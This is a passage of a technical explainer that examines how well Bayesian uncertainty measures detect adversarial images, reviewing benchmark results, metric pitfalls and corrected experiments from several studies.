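Only 80 of the 575 alarms are real, about 14%. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Researchers often use such balanced sets, but the result is a poor guide to a stream in which attacks are rare. If 1% of images are attacked, the detector would have to flag no more than 0.8% of the clean images for at least half of its alarms to be real.

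The same reasoning applies to any small region of the plane. If π is the share of attacked images, then

odds that an image there is attacked = π/(1 − π) × (density of attacked images there)/(density of clean images there)

where each density is relative to the image's own set. With π at 1%, the attacked images have to be 99 times as dense as the clean ones before the odds are even. Two panels that look equally bright in some region give a density ratio of 1 at best, so an image in that region has a 1% chance of being an attack, the same as before anyone looked at the plot.

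Nobody knows π in advance, and an attacker can change it at will. The share of useful alarms also depends on what counts as a bad image, because an alarm on a clean image is still useful if the classifier got that image wrong. If the classifier is 99% accurate on the clean images, it misclassifies 99 of them. Suppose 60 of those are among the 495 clean images flagged. Then 140 of the 575 alarms, or 24%, are worth checking.

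### AUROC

Each threshold on model uncertainty gives a pair of rates, such as the 80% and 5% above. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the share of clean images flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of attacked images flagged on the vertical. AUROC, the area under this curve, equals the chance that a random attacked image has a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting half. If the attacked images score 0.6 and 0.3 and the clean ones 0.4 and 0.1, the attacked image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

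The rate of attacks has no effect on AUROC, because the comparison always takes one image from each group. This makes results from different test sets easier to compare, but it also means that AUROC can't show whether 94% or 14% of the alarms are real.

AUROC also averages over every threshold, including those that flag half of the clean images, which few users would tolerate. The ROC curve never falls from left to right, so a detector with a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 80% at one threshold can have an AUROC anywhere from 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 to 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99.

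Reversing the order of a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. A value close to 0 therefore means the score separates the groups well, but in the opposite direction. A value of 0.5 usually means the score doesn't separate them at all.

### Selective accuracy

Selective accuracy measures how well a classifier does when it can decline to answer. It is the classifier's accuracy on the inputs that remain after it rejects the fraction r with the highest uncertainty. If uncertainty is a good guide to errors, selective accuracy rises with r. Feng and colleagues average it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

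If half of a test set is clean and half is attacked, and the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, accuracy starts at 50%. Feng and colleagues treat a perfect detector's curve as a straight line that reaches 100% at a rejection rate of 50% and stays there. Accuracy then averages 75% over the first half of the curve and 100% over the second, or 87.5% overall. A detector that rejects at random stays at 50%. A fully reversed detector rejects all the clean images first, so accuracy falls from 50% to 0% and averages 12.5% by the same calculation.

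The curve isn't a straight line, however. Out of 200 images, rejecting 50 attacked ones leaves 100 clean and 50 attacked, an accuracy of 66.7%, where the line has 75%. In general the perfect detector keeps all the clean images, half of the total, among the 1 − r that remain:

A(r) = 0.5/(1 − r) for r up to 0.5, and 1 after that

The area under this curve is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5, or 84.7%. For the reversed detector, the curve is (0.5 − r)/(1 − r) up to r = 0.5 and 0 after that. Its area is 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2, or 15.3%. The lowest averages in Feng and colleagues' benchmark are just above 15%, which fits a lower limit of 15.3% better than one of 12.5%.

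If the clean share is c instead of a half, the same steps give c(1 − ln c) for the perfect detector and c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c) for the reversed one.

| Detector | Half attacked, straight line | Half attacked, exact | 1% attacked, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.5% | 84.7% | 99.995% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Fully reversed | 12.5% | 15.3% | 94.4% |

When 1% of the test inputs are attacked, a detector that rejects every clean input before any attacked one still has an average selective accuracy of 94.4%. An average selective accuracy therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the share of attacked inputs in the test set and the average that random rejection would give on it.

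Selective accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the detector. Rejecting a misclassified clean image raises it, but rejecting an attacked image that the classifier got right doesn't. In an AUROC for attacked against clean images, the first rejection counts as an error and the second as correct.

### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal ran the best-known early test of this idea on realistic photographs. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a dropout layer and a new output layer for two classes, cat and dog. Only the new part of the network used dropout, and each image went through it 20 times.

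The positives in their AUROC were adversarial images, and the negatives were a mixture of unaltered test photographs and test photographs with Gaussian noise added. Including noise was sensible, since a detector that responds to any disturbance would then score badly. Their attacks at ε = 5 (on the brightness scale of 0 to 255) included a one-step fast gradient attack, the basic iterative method, and a version of the iterative method with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the direction of earlier ones.

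| Attack, ε = 5 | Attacks that changed the label | Mutual information | Same, successful attacks only | Predictive entropy | Entropy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 90.0% | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.071 | 0.929 |
| Fast gradient | 56.3% | 0.557 | 0.497 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| Momentum iterative | 91.7% | 0.657 | 0.669 | 0.048 | 0.952 |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful for detection. For attacks made with the basic iterative method, it was higher for the adversarial image in 73% of pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.73. That is too low for a working alarm. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with this AUROC would catch about 22% of attacks while flagging 5% of the negatives. In the earlier stream of 10,000 images, if the negatives were like those in the experiment, about 4% of its alarms would be real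 attacks.

Entropy separated the two groups much better than mutual information did, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. Its AUROC was 0.071, which becomes 0.929 when the ranking is reversed. Smith and Gal observe that the network was more certain about the adversarial images than about the negatives. They suspect that the dataset contains many photographs that are ambiguous to the network.

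With two classes, predictive entropy depends only on confidence, so 0.929 is also the AUROC of plain confidence when high confidence is treated as the sign of an attack. This would be a poor detector in practice, because it would first flag the clearest pictures of cats and dogs, and an attacker could evade it by stopping as soon as the label changes. Its user would also have to decide before seeing the results that high confidence signals an attack, although the theory predicted the opposite.

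The adversarial image had the lower entropy in 92.9% of pairs and the higher mutual information in 72.8%. Apart from ties, both must hold in at least 92.9 + 72.8 − 100 = 65.7% of pairs, which places the adversarial image further right and higher up on the footprint than the negative. The 2017 hypothesis predicted this odd arrangement, in which a confident answer has unusual disagreement behind it. The arrangement could equally mean that something was wrong with the negatives.

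### The 2024 re-examination

Feng and colleagues went through Smith and Gal's code and found three errors.

The first concerns batch normalisation, a step inside the network that rescales each unit's activations using a mean and a variance. During training these come from the current batch of images, but at test time they should be fixed values stored from training. Smith and Gal's code left the step in training mode, probably because the same software switch also keeps dropout on. They also ran clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches. An image's score could therefore depend on the other images in its batch, which were all of the same kind. This may have helped the detector tell the kinds apart, but a deployed detector wouldn't receive its inputs sorted by kind.

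The second error was in the noisy images. Their pixel values were on a scale of 0 to 255, shifted to centre on zero, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. Nearly every pixel became 0 or 1, so the photographs lost most of their content and looked more alike. The network's draws agreed closely on them, which gave these negatives very low mutual information.

This could account for much of the reported success. An AUROC against mixed negatives is the average of the AUROCs against each kind, weighted by each kind's share of the negatives. If half the negatives were noisy and all of them scored below every adversarial image, an overall AUROC of 0.728 would mean an AUROC of only 0.456 against clean photographs, slightly worse than guessing. Feng and colleagues don't report this split, but they say that the noisy images made the ROC curves misleadingly good, and that correcting only the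 batch normalisation made this effect stronger.

The third error was a doubled softmax. The attack software treated the dropout network's outputs as logits and applied a softmax to them, but they were already probabilities. A second softmax turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27. Feng and colleagues say that this weakens the attack. It does distort the gradient when there are many classes, but with two classes the damage should be small. The loss still falls as the true class's probability rises, so the gradient at each pixel has the same sign with one softmax or two, and the basic iterative method uses only the sign. Rounding could still matter where the gradient is close to zero. The 90% success rate also suggests that the attack was working, so the other two errors probably contributed more to the result.

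After correcting all three, Feng and colleagues repeated the test with an ε of 10, for which Smith and Gal had reported an AUROC of 0.708. The selective-accuracy curves were flat or falling, and rejecting by mutual information was no better than rejecting by predictive entropy. They found no remaining evidence that the method detects adversarial examples. The result for predictive entropy was to be expected, because Smith and Gal's AUROC for it already implied that the network would reject the negatives first.

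Feng and colleagues then tried a stronger attack. It first fools the network with dropout switched off, then takes 40 more steps to lower the dropout network's uncertainty. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector failed again.

They published no corrected AUROC to compare with 0.728 or 0.708, and they note that AUROC and average selective accuracy aren't comparable. But if the classifier gets all the clean images right and all the attacked ones wrong, a flat curve means that the rejected images contain the same share of attacks as the accepted ones at every threshold, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5.

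Two simple checks could have exposed the first two errors in 2018. One is to score the same photograph in several batches, alongside different images each time, and see whether its uncertainty changes. The other is to report AUROC separately against clean and noisy images, and to look at a few of the noisy images before using them.

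## Wrong predictions with high confidence and low uncertainty

A footprint can't help catch a wrong prediction whose point lands among the clean data, at high confidence and low model uncertainty. Smith and Gal's dropout network made such a prediction when it classified a smear as a 2, but few users would ever submit a nonsense image like that. An attacker, however, can start from a normal image and search for inputs that land in this region.

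### A definition with two conditions

Grosse and colleagues wrote this search down as an optimisation problem. For an image x, they look for the smallest change δ that meets two conditions:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to
confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. The classifier has two classes, and the confidence is the probability of the wrong class, so any image that meets the confidence condition is misclassified. They call the resulting images high-confidence-low-uncertainty examples.

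The condition on uncertainty compares an attacked image only with its own original, so it is stricter for some images than for others. Suppose an original has a confidence of 0.7 and a mutual information of 0.08 nats. An attacked version with a confidence of 0.96 in the wrong class and the same mutual information satisfies the definition. But if clean images at 0.96 typically have 0.01 nats, the attacked image's mutual information is still unusually high for its confidence. An original at 0.999 can have at most 0.008 nats, so its attacked version would satisfy the definition only if the draws agreed almost completely.

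Grosse and colleagues ran the search on a Gaussian process classifier because it is smoother than a Bayesian neural network, whose uncertainty changes too abruptly from one image to the next. They trained the classifier on only 750 examples per task. The tasks were spam detection, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of FashionMNIST items. The search succeeded every time, although the confidence often stopped at about 0.948, just short of the target.

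They also ran it without the condition on uncertainty. The average size of the change per feature was nearly the same:

| Task | Confidence condition only | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

So on these tasks, an attacker can keep the uncertainty low with almost no extra difficulty. Adding this condition did lower the uncertainty on every task except distinguishing trousers from ankle boots. Grosse and colleagues conclude that confidence and uncertainty depend on slightly different features of the input.

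A Gaussian process's uncertainty usually shrinks near training points, whichever class they belong to. Moving an image of a 3 towards the training images of 8s can therefore raise the confidence in 8 and reduce the uncertainty at the same time. This conflicts with the 2017 view that an attack pushes an image away from all the data.

Adversarial examples usually involve only a slight change to the input, but some of these involve a larger one. For trousers versus ankle boots, the average change per feature was 0.194, which Grosse and colleagues call large.

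### Transfer to Bayesian networks

The attacker in these experiments knew only the first Gaussian process. Grosse and colleagues tested the attacker's examples on a conventional network, a Bayesian network and a second Gaussian process trained on different data. They report a significant drop in accuracy on all three.

For comparison, they used an established attack by Carlini and Wagner, aimed at the conventional network and set to favour confident errors. The other models withstood it better, with accuracies from about 50% to over 90%. The Bayesian network's uncertainty was also, as one would hope, low on images it got right and high on images it got wrong.

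This pattern reversed on the high-confidence-low-uncertainty examples. The Bayesian network often had high confidence and low uncertainty when it was wrong, and it had low confidence on some of the images it classified correctly. Rejecting the most uncertain predictions would have discarded correct answers and kept errors.

Grosse and colleagues infer that different Bayesian models learn similar patterns of uncertainty, and that uncertainty measures therefore can't serve as a defence. Their evidence is thin for such a general conclusion, as it consists of histograms for five small two-class problems. But it does show that an attacker can produce inputs that a Bayesian network classifies with high confidence and low uncertainty without having access to that network.

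### Four Bayesian methods under three attacks

After working with the cats-and-dogs code, Feng and colleagues built their own benchmark, with ten-class problems and attackers who know the network under test. They compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout, Bayes by Backprop and function-space variational inference. Function-space variational inference, the strongest recent method, approximates the posterior over the functions a network computes rather than over its weights.

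The networks were a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The attack budgets were the usual 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM and 40-step PGD targeted only the averaged prediction. A combined attack targeted the prediction first and then the uncertainty, within the same budget.

The table shows the average selective accuracy, in per cent, on test sets that were half clean and half attacked images. If the classifier gets every attacked image wrong and every clean one right, random rejection scores 50, a perfect detector scores 84.7, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 15.3.

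| Data | Method | FGSM | PGD | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | Function-space | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
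| FashionMNIST | Function-space | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayes by Backprop | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Replacing the attacked half with images that had Gaussian noise of the same size left every score above 97, so the failure is specific to attacks.

Two FGSM scores on MNIST exceed the 84.7 of a perfect detector because the networks still classify some FGSM digits correctly. The function-space network classified 41.9% of them correctly, so its accuracy before any rejection was (99.3 + 41.9)/2 = 70.6%, and random rejection would have kept it there. Its score of 88.5 is 17.9 points above that random level, a smaller gain than dropout's 28.5 points (from 54.8 to 83.3). All eleven FGSM scores are 9 to 29 points above their random levels, so uncertainty does help against FGSM, as Rawat and colleagues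 proposed in 2017.

PGD cut the accuracy on attacked images to a few per cent, so the random level is 49 to 50 in every row. Ten of the eleven PGD scores are below that level. In those cases, the networks' uncertainty was lower on attacked images than on clean ones, and a user would have done better to ignore it.

The exception is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST. It still scored 60.2 under the combined attack, about 30% of the way from random rejection to perfect detection. On FashionMNIST it scored 41.3, below random but well above the other three methods. Feng and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 result for it because it required too much computation, and they leave open how bigger networks would behave.

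The experiment can't separate two possible explanations for the exception, the quality of the draws and their variety. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo may do better because it samples the true posterior, which would fit Smith and Gal's view that poor draws cause the holes in a network's uncertainty. Variety could also explain it, because the attacks used ten draws at each step, while the predictions averaged 100. If the draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo differ more from one another, an attack fitted to ten of them would carry over less well to the rest. Feng and colleagues saw no need to use more draws, since the attacks already broke the predictions, but the uncertainty score might be more sensitive to the number of draws.

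The sampler may also have explored the posterior poorly. Feng and colleagues describe a run that discarded 100 samples and kept the next 100, which is short for this method. They trained on 10,000 MNIST images and report about 96% accuracy for this setup, but their main results give 99.3%, so it isn't clear whether they are describing the network in the table.

Feng and colleagues used predictive entropy as the rejection score in this benchmark because they had found no advantage in mutual information. The scores therefore don't show whether the attacked images had unusual mutual information given their confidence.

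### Why repeated steps lower the uncertainty

Feng and colleagues observed that PGD attacks, which targeted only the prediction, also lowered the uncertainty. The loss that the attack increases may explain why.

If p̄ is the average probability of the true class, the loss is −ln p̄. With two classes, predictive entropy is highest at p̄ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.693. An attack that stops as soon as the predicted label changes leaves the image just past this peak. Beyond that point, entropy falls as the loss rises, so an attack that continues until p̄ is 0.01 ends with a loss of 4.6 and an entropy of 0.056 nats.

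The draws must then agree as well. At most a fraction 2p̄ of them can give the true class a probability of 0.5 or more, since otherwise the average probability for that class would exceed p̄. At p̄ = 0.01, that is at most one draw in 50.

The gradient shows how the attack gets there. With two classes, let gₘ be the gap between the true and the wrong logit in draw m, and pₘ the probability that this draw gives to the true class. Then

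gradient of −ln p̄ = −Σₘ pₘ(1 − pₘ)∇gₘ / Σₘ pₘ

A draw that already gives the true class almost no probability has a weight near 0, so the attack does little to change it further. Suppose nine of ten draws give the true class a probability of 0.01 and one still gives it 0.9. The image is already misclassified at a confidence of 0.901, and a detector can flag it only because that one draw disagrees with the rest. That draw supplies half of the total weight in the sum. If the logit gaps are about equally sensitive to the pixels, half of the attack's update goes toward making that draw agree with the others.

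Repeated gradient steps tend to build up a single wrong class, although with ten classes the loss only requires every draw to give the true class a low probability, and the draws could in principle favor different wrong classes. This happens because the gradient raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to its current probability. If the probabilities are 0.6 for the true class, 0.3 for a second and 0.1 for a third, the second gets three times the weight of the third. Once the probabilities have moved to 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05, it gets fifteen times the weight.

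FGSM computes one gradient, at the original image, where the true class usually has nearly all the probability. The direction of that gradient may be a poor choice by the end of the step. Some images stay on the correct side of the boundary, and others end up near it or in a region where several wrong classes share the probability. This fits the histograms of Feng and colleagues, in which FGSM never brought the uncertainty below that of clean images.

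This explanation also fits the dropout results of Feinman and colleagues, where uncertainty was lower when their iterative attack continued past the first error. But the explanation is still an inference from the formula. A direct test would record p̄ and the spread of the draws after each step of the attack.

### Lower entropy in an image-text model

The same effect appears in CLIP, a much larger model that has no draws. CLIP is trained on pairs of images and captions. To classify an image, it compares it with a short text for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and applies a softmax to the similarities. It needs no training on the particular classes.

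Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked CLIP on 16 datasets, changing each pixel by at most 1/255. The three attacks were PGD, one based on Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack (a standard collection of strong attacks). On most of the datasets, accuracy and predictive entropy fell together under all three, so CLIP's predictions became more confident as more of them were wrong.

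CLIP gives a single set of probabilities per image, so this result concerns total uncertainty and doesn't show how an ensemble of such models would disagree. On a footprint, the result appears as a shift to the right. It does show that the effect isn't limited to small Bayesian networks or large perturbations.

Lu and colleagues also propose a remedy. They convert the similarities into the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. For class k with similarity sₖ, the parameter is

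αₖ = exp((sₖ + 1)/τ′), with τ′ = 0.07

The relative sizes of the Dirichlet parameters αₖ give the class probabilities, and their total measures how much evidence supports those probabilities. An ordinary softmax discards this total. The method then trains CLIP's image encoder on attacked images and penalizes divergence between the Dirichlet distributions for the attacked and clean versions of each image.

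The training raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from under 6% to 30.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 64.5% to 54.2%. Entropy dropped less under attack, and the ordering of clean and attacked images became more consistent. Matching only the softmax probabilities gave lower accuracy, at 45.0% on clean images and 29.1% under AutoAttack, which supports keeping the total evidence. On satellite images, the method got only 2.3% right under AutoAttack, compared with 11.4% for an older method.

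The penalty trains the model to give attacked images the same class probabilities and uncertainty as their clean originals, rather than high uncertainty. If it worked perfectly, attacked and clean points would coincide on the plot and the predictions would be right. Where it works only partly, it doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors will have high uncertainty.

Lu and colleagues also report a measure of epistemic uncertainty, C/(α₀ + C), where C is the number of classes and α₀ the total evidence. It doesn't measure disagreement between draws, so it can't be compared with the vertical axis of a footprint. They change the temperature and replace very large values with a smoother function to keep the numbers manageable, and they argue that this affects only the size of the values, not their order. That is true within a single class but not for the total evidence. For example, similarities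 of 0.30 and 0.10 give more total evidence than 0.22 and 0.22 under the exponential formula, but less under a nearly linear one. The finding about predictive entropy doesn't depend on this step.

### Moving the uncertainty and leaving the label alone

An attacker may want to change only a classifier's uncertainty. Feng and colleagues describe an attack by Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) that makes a classifier less certain about images it gets right and more certain about images it gets wrong. The attack works on conventional and dropout networks and requires the true labels. Ledda and colleagues (2023) also study attacks that target uncertainty as a goal separate from causing errors.

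Such an attack doesn't change overall accuracy, so someone who checks only that won't notice it. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and its uncertainty ranks all 100 errors above the correct predictions. Rejecting the most uncertain 10% of predictions leaves 100% accuracy. If the attack reverses the ranking, the same rule discards 100 correct predictions, and accuracy on the remaining 900 is 800/900, or 88.9%. Rejecting the most uncertain half lowers accuracy to 80%.

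A footprint would show the change, but it wouldn't show that an attack had occurred. The limits on where points can fall don't depend on which class the classifier predicts, so it is mathematically possible for an attacker to keep every label fixed and still move points anywhere in the permitted region.

Feng and colleagues tested the related case of images from unknown classes. A digit classifier is always wrong about a shoe, so an attacker only needs to make the shoe look familiar, not change the predicted label. The researchers mixed known and unknown images in equal parts and attacked only the unknown ones, aiming to lower the model's uncertainty. The table shows the average selective accuracy, again in per cent.

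| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 83.9 | 47.2 | – | – |
| Dropout | 83.9 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 83.9 | 18.0 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| Function-space | 84.1 | 15.5 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

Detection of unfamiliar images on MNIST was almost perfect without an attack. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 networks rejected practically every familiar image before any unfamiliar one. The function-space method had the best scores on both datasets without an attack and the worst under attack, so good performance on ordinary unfamiliar images doesn't predict good performance against an adversary. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again did best under attack, though slightly worse than random rejection.

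### Can averaging protect a Bayesian network?

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical argument that Bayesian networks should resist these attacks. The argument starts from the idea that real images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. If a network fits the data perfectly, its loss is zero everywhere on that part. The gradient of the loss can then point only away from the data, which is the direction a gradient-based attack must take.

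The training data don't constrain a network's slope in directions that lead away from them. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that for any infinitely wide network with a given slope in those directions, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope. A single trained network has only one of these slopes, while a Bayesian average includes many, which might cancel out.

The main theorem shows that they do cancel under certain conditions. The network must be infinitely wide, with independent normal priors, and the average must be over the true posterior. The data must also lie in a linear subspace, such as a flat plane through the origin. In this limit the network becomes a Gaussian process, and in the simplest case its average output is

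f̄(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ g(x·xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training images, the aᵢ are fixed numbers and g is a smooth function. The slope in a direction v is

Σᵢ aᵢ g′(x·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ)

If v is at right angles to every training image, each v·xᵢ is 0, and so is the slope.

The border pixels of MNIST, for example, are black in every training digit. Lighting one is a change at right angles to all of those digits, so the average output doesn't respond at first. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the slopes of the individual draws still vary, so the draws spread out while the average stays the same. This is very close to what Rawat and colleagues hoped to see.

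But the example also shows how little the theorem covers. An attack on a digit can change the pixels that carry ink, and tens of thousands of training digits probably span nearly every direction among those pixels, which would leave few directions at right angles to all the digits. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately for curved sets of data, because distant training images often have little influence on a prediction. That is plausible, but they don't prove it. The theorem also describes the slope at a point on the data, not the prediction at a distance ε from that point.

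The experiments are where the dispute lies. Bortolussi and colleagues and an earlier paper by the same group reported that Bayesian networks on MNIST kept well over 90% accuracy under FGSM and PGD. Feng and colleagues reran the attacks with corrected code:

| Method | Attack | Reported accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
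| Bayes by Backprop | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Bayes by Backprop | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Part of the problem was a doubled softmax, as in the cats-and-dogs code. The networks also produced very large logits. If the true class's logit is 100 higher than any other, the computer rounds that class's probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Rounding causes this, although it looks like the vanishing gradient that the theorem predicts. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while calculating the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

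The original code also averaged the gradients of the separate draws' losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. In the example with nine draws at 0.01 and one at 0.9, this gives the draw at 0.9 only about 1% of the total weight, while using the average prediction would give it about half. The attack therefore keeps changing the input to fool draws it has already fooled.

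Feng and colleagues call the theoretical analysis correct and dispute only that it explains the reported robustness. Bortolussi and colleagues also report that their networks resist gradient-free attacks. The corrected PGD results weaken this evidence too, because they show that adversarial examples existed within the budget, whether or not the gradient-free attacks found them.

Even a sound version of the theorem for real networks would protect only the predicted label, not a detector that flags adversarial examples by their uncertainty. Bortolussi and colleagues themselves note that well-designed attacks easily fool such detectors.

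### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, is the defence that has lasted longest. Feng and colleagues point out that in a Bayesian network, replacing the training data with attacked versions also changes the posterior. Draws from this new posterior no longer represent the models that are plausible given the original images, so a footprint made from them shows disagreement within a different set of models.

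In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested whether adversarial training improves conventional networks' uncertainty estimates along with their accuracy. They compared six existing training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under the same conditions and found that the two don't reliably improve together. Several methods that made a network harder to fool also made it worse at ranking its errors.

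They propose evidential adversarial training. The network produces a Dirichlet parameter αₖ for each class, and a penalty keeps the logarithms of these parameters similar for the clean and attacked versions of an image. If no logarithm moves by more than ρ, the odds of any class against the rest change by a factor of at most exp(2ρ). A probability of 0.6 would then stay between 0.55 and 0.65 with ρ = 0.1, but could move anywhere between 0.17 and 0.92 with ρ = 1.

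This explains how training could narrow the range over which an attacker can move the uncertainty, but the guarantee depends on ρ being small. Training makes ρ small on average for the attacks used in training, and nothing ensures that ρ is small for a new image or a stronger attack.

Sournac and colleagues measure the quality of the uncertainty with the share of all images that a classifier both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all acceptance rates. A lower value is better. The measure depends on accuracy as well as on the ranking. For accuracy a and error rate e = 1 − a,

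score = a·e·(1 − AUROC) + e²/2

where AUROC measures how well the uncertainty ranks errors above correct predictions. Solving for AUROC separates the two parts. The table does this for a large network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255 and basic data augmentation. IKL-AT and TRADES-EMFF are two recent methods from the comparison.

| Training | Accuracy | Score | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
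| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 0.98 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 0.93 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 14.0% | 0.93 |
| Evidential | 55.4% | 10.7% | 0.97 |

The results support their main claim. IKL-AT is more accurate than standard adversarial training but ranks its errors less well. At least in this setting, evidential training has the best score because it is nearly as accurate as IKL-AT and ranks its errors nearly as well as the standard method.

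The method generates its training attacks by looking for the largest change in the evidence, but it may not need to. When Sournac and colleagues used an ordinary attack on the label instead, average accuracy over clean and attacked images was almost the same (71.3% against 71.5%) and the score was slightly better (6.4% against 6.7%). The penalty was essential, since average accuracy fell to 20.1% without it.

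Differences between the tests may explain why Sournac and colleagues get an AUROC of 0.97 under attack while Feng and colleagues report failures. Sournac and colleagues test networks trained to resist attack, and they measure how well uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones among attacked images, not attacked images from clean ones. AutoAttack also commonly returns the original image when it can't cause an error, so many of the correct predictions may be for unaltered images. Most importantly, their test attacks target the label alone. A detector has to pass a harder test, in which the attack targets both the label and the uncertainty, like the combined attack in the 2024 benchmark.

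### What an adversarial footprint has to state

For the same network, the points for "adversarial" images can fall in very different parts of the plot depending on the attack. The function-space network on MNIST scored 88.5, 38.8 and 17.5 under three attacks with the same budget. Anyone who saw only the FGSM points would think the detector worked. The plot's caption therefore has to name the attack, including the number of steps and whether it stops at the first error.

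A description of an attack also has to name its target, which can be the averaged prediction, a single draw or a different network, as in 2017. Feng and colleagues re-examined a Bayesian network whose developers had attacked one randomly chosen draw, again with softmax applied twice. At ε = 0.3, the network's accuracy was 25.3% under that version of FGSM and 8.6% under a corrected attack on the averaged prediction.

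The budget needs a number, a distance measure and a pixel scale, because 0.3 on raw pixels differs from 0.3 after preprocessing. One budget isn't enough to support a general claim. Feng and colleagues tested detection at the standard budgets and left smaller ones to future work. They found that accuracy at small budgets varied a good deal with random seeds and training settings.

Finally, the caption has to specify whether the attacker knew the uncertainty measure and tried to lower it. If the attacker did not, the plot shows how well the detector works against someone unaware of it. A complete caption for one of the plots in the 2024 benchmark might read: "PGD, 40 steps, on the averaged prediction of ten draws; at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1; attacker knows the weights but does not target uncertainty; accuracy on attacked images 0.6%."

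## What model uncertainty adds once confidence is known

Most classifiers face ordinary changes in their inputs, such as a new camera or an unknown kind of object, more often than deliberate attacks. Average model uncertainty and the number of errors usually rise on these shifted inputs. That alone doesn't justify a second axis, because confidence usually falls at the same time. A joint plot is more useful for checking whether shifted inputs have higher model uncertainty than unshifted inputs with the same confidence.

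### Higher on average, equal at every level

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives only three levels of confidence, and that mutual information depends on the level alone:

| Confidence | Mutual information, ordinary | Mutual information, shifted | Share of ordinary images | Share of shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5% | 30% |
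| All images | 0.063 | 0.214 | 100% | 100% |

Average mutual information more than triples under the shift, entirely because the shift moves images to lower confidence. At each confidence level, it is the same for shifted and unshifted images. Mutual information and confidence both detect shifted images with an AUROC of 0.715, but among images at the same confidence level, mutual information does no better than chance.

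*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that the average epistemic uncertainty of a CIFAR-10 ensemble rose from 0.037 on the ordinary test set to 0.176 under the heaviest corruptions, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%. An uncertainty estimate that a single network can also supply rose by a similar factor, from 0.136 to 0.593. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty may have added information that the second estimate lacked, but these averages don't show whether it did.

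### Disagreement among equally uncertain networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, made a closely related comparison. They measure total uncertainty with squares instead of logarithms:

U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

This is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the class probabilities p will differ. For an ensemble of M networks it splits exactly into two parts:

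U(p̄) = Σₖ Vₖ + (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ)

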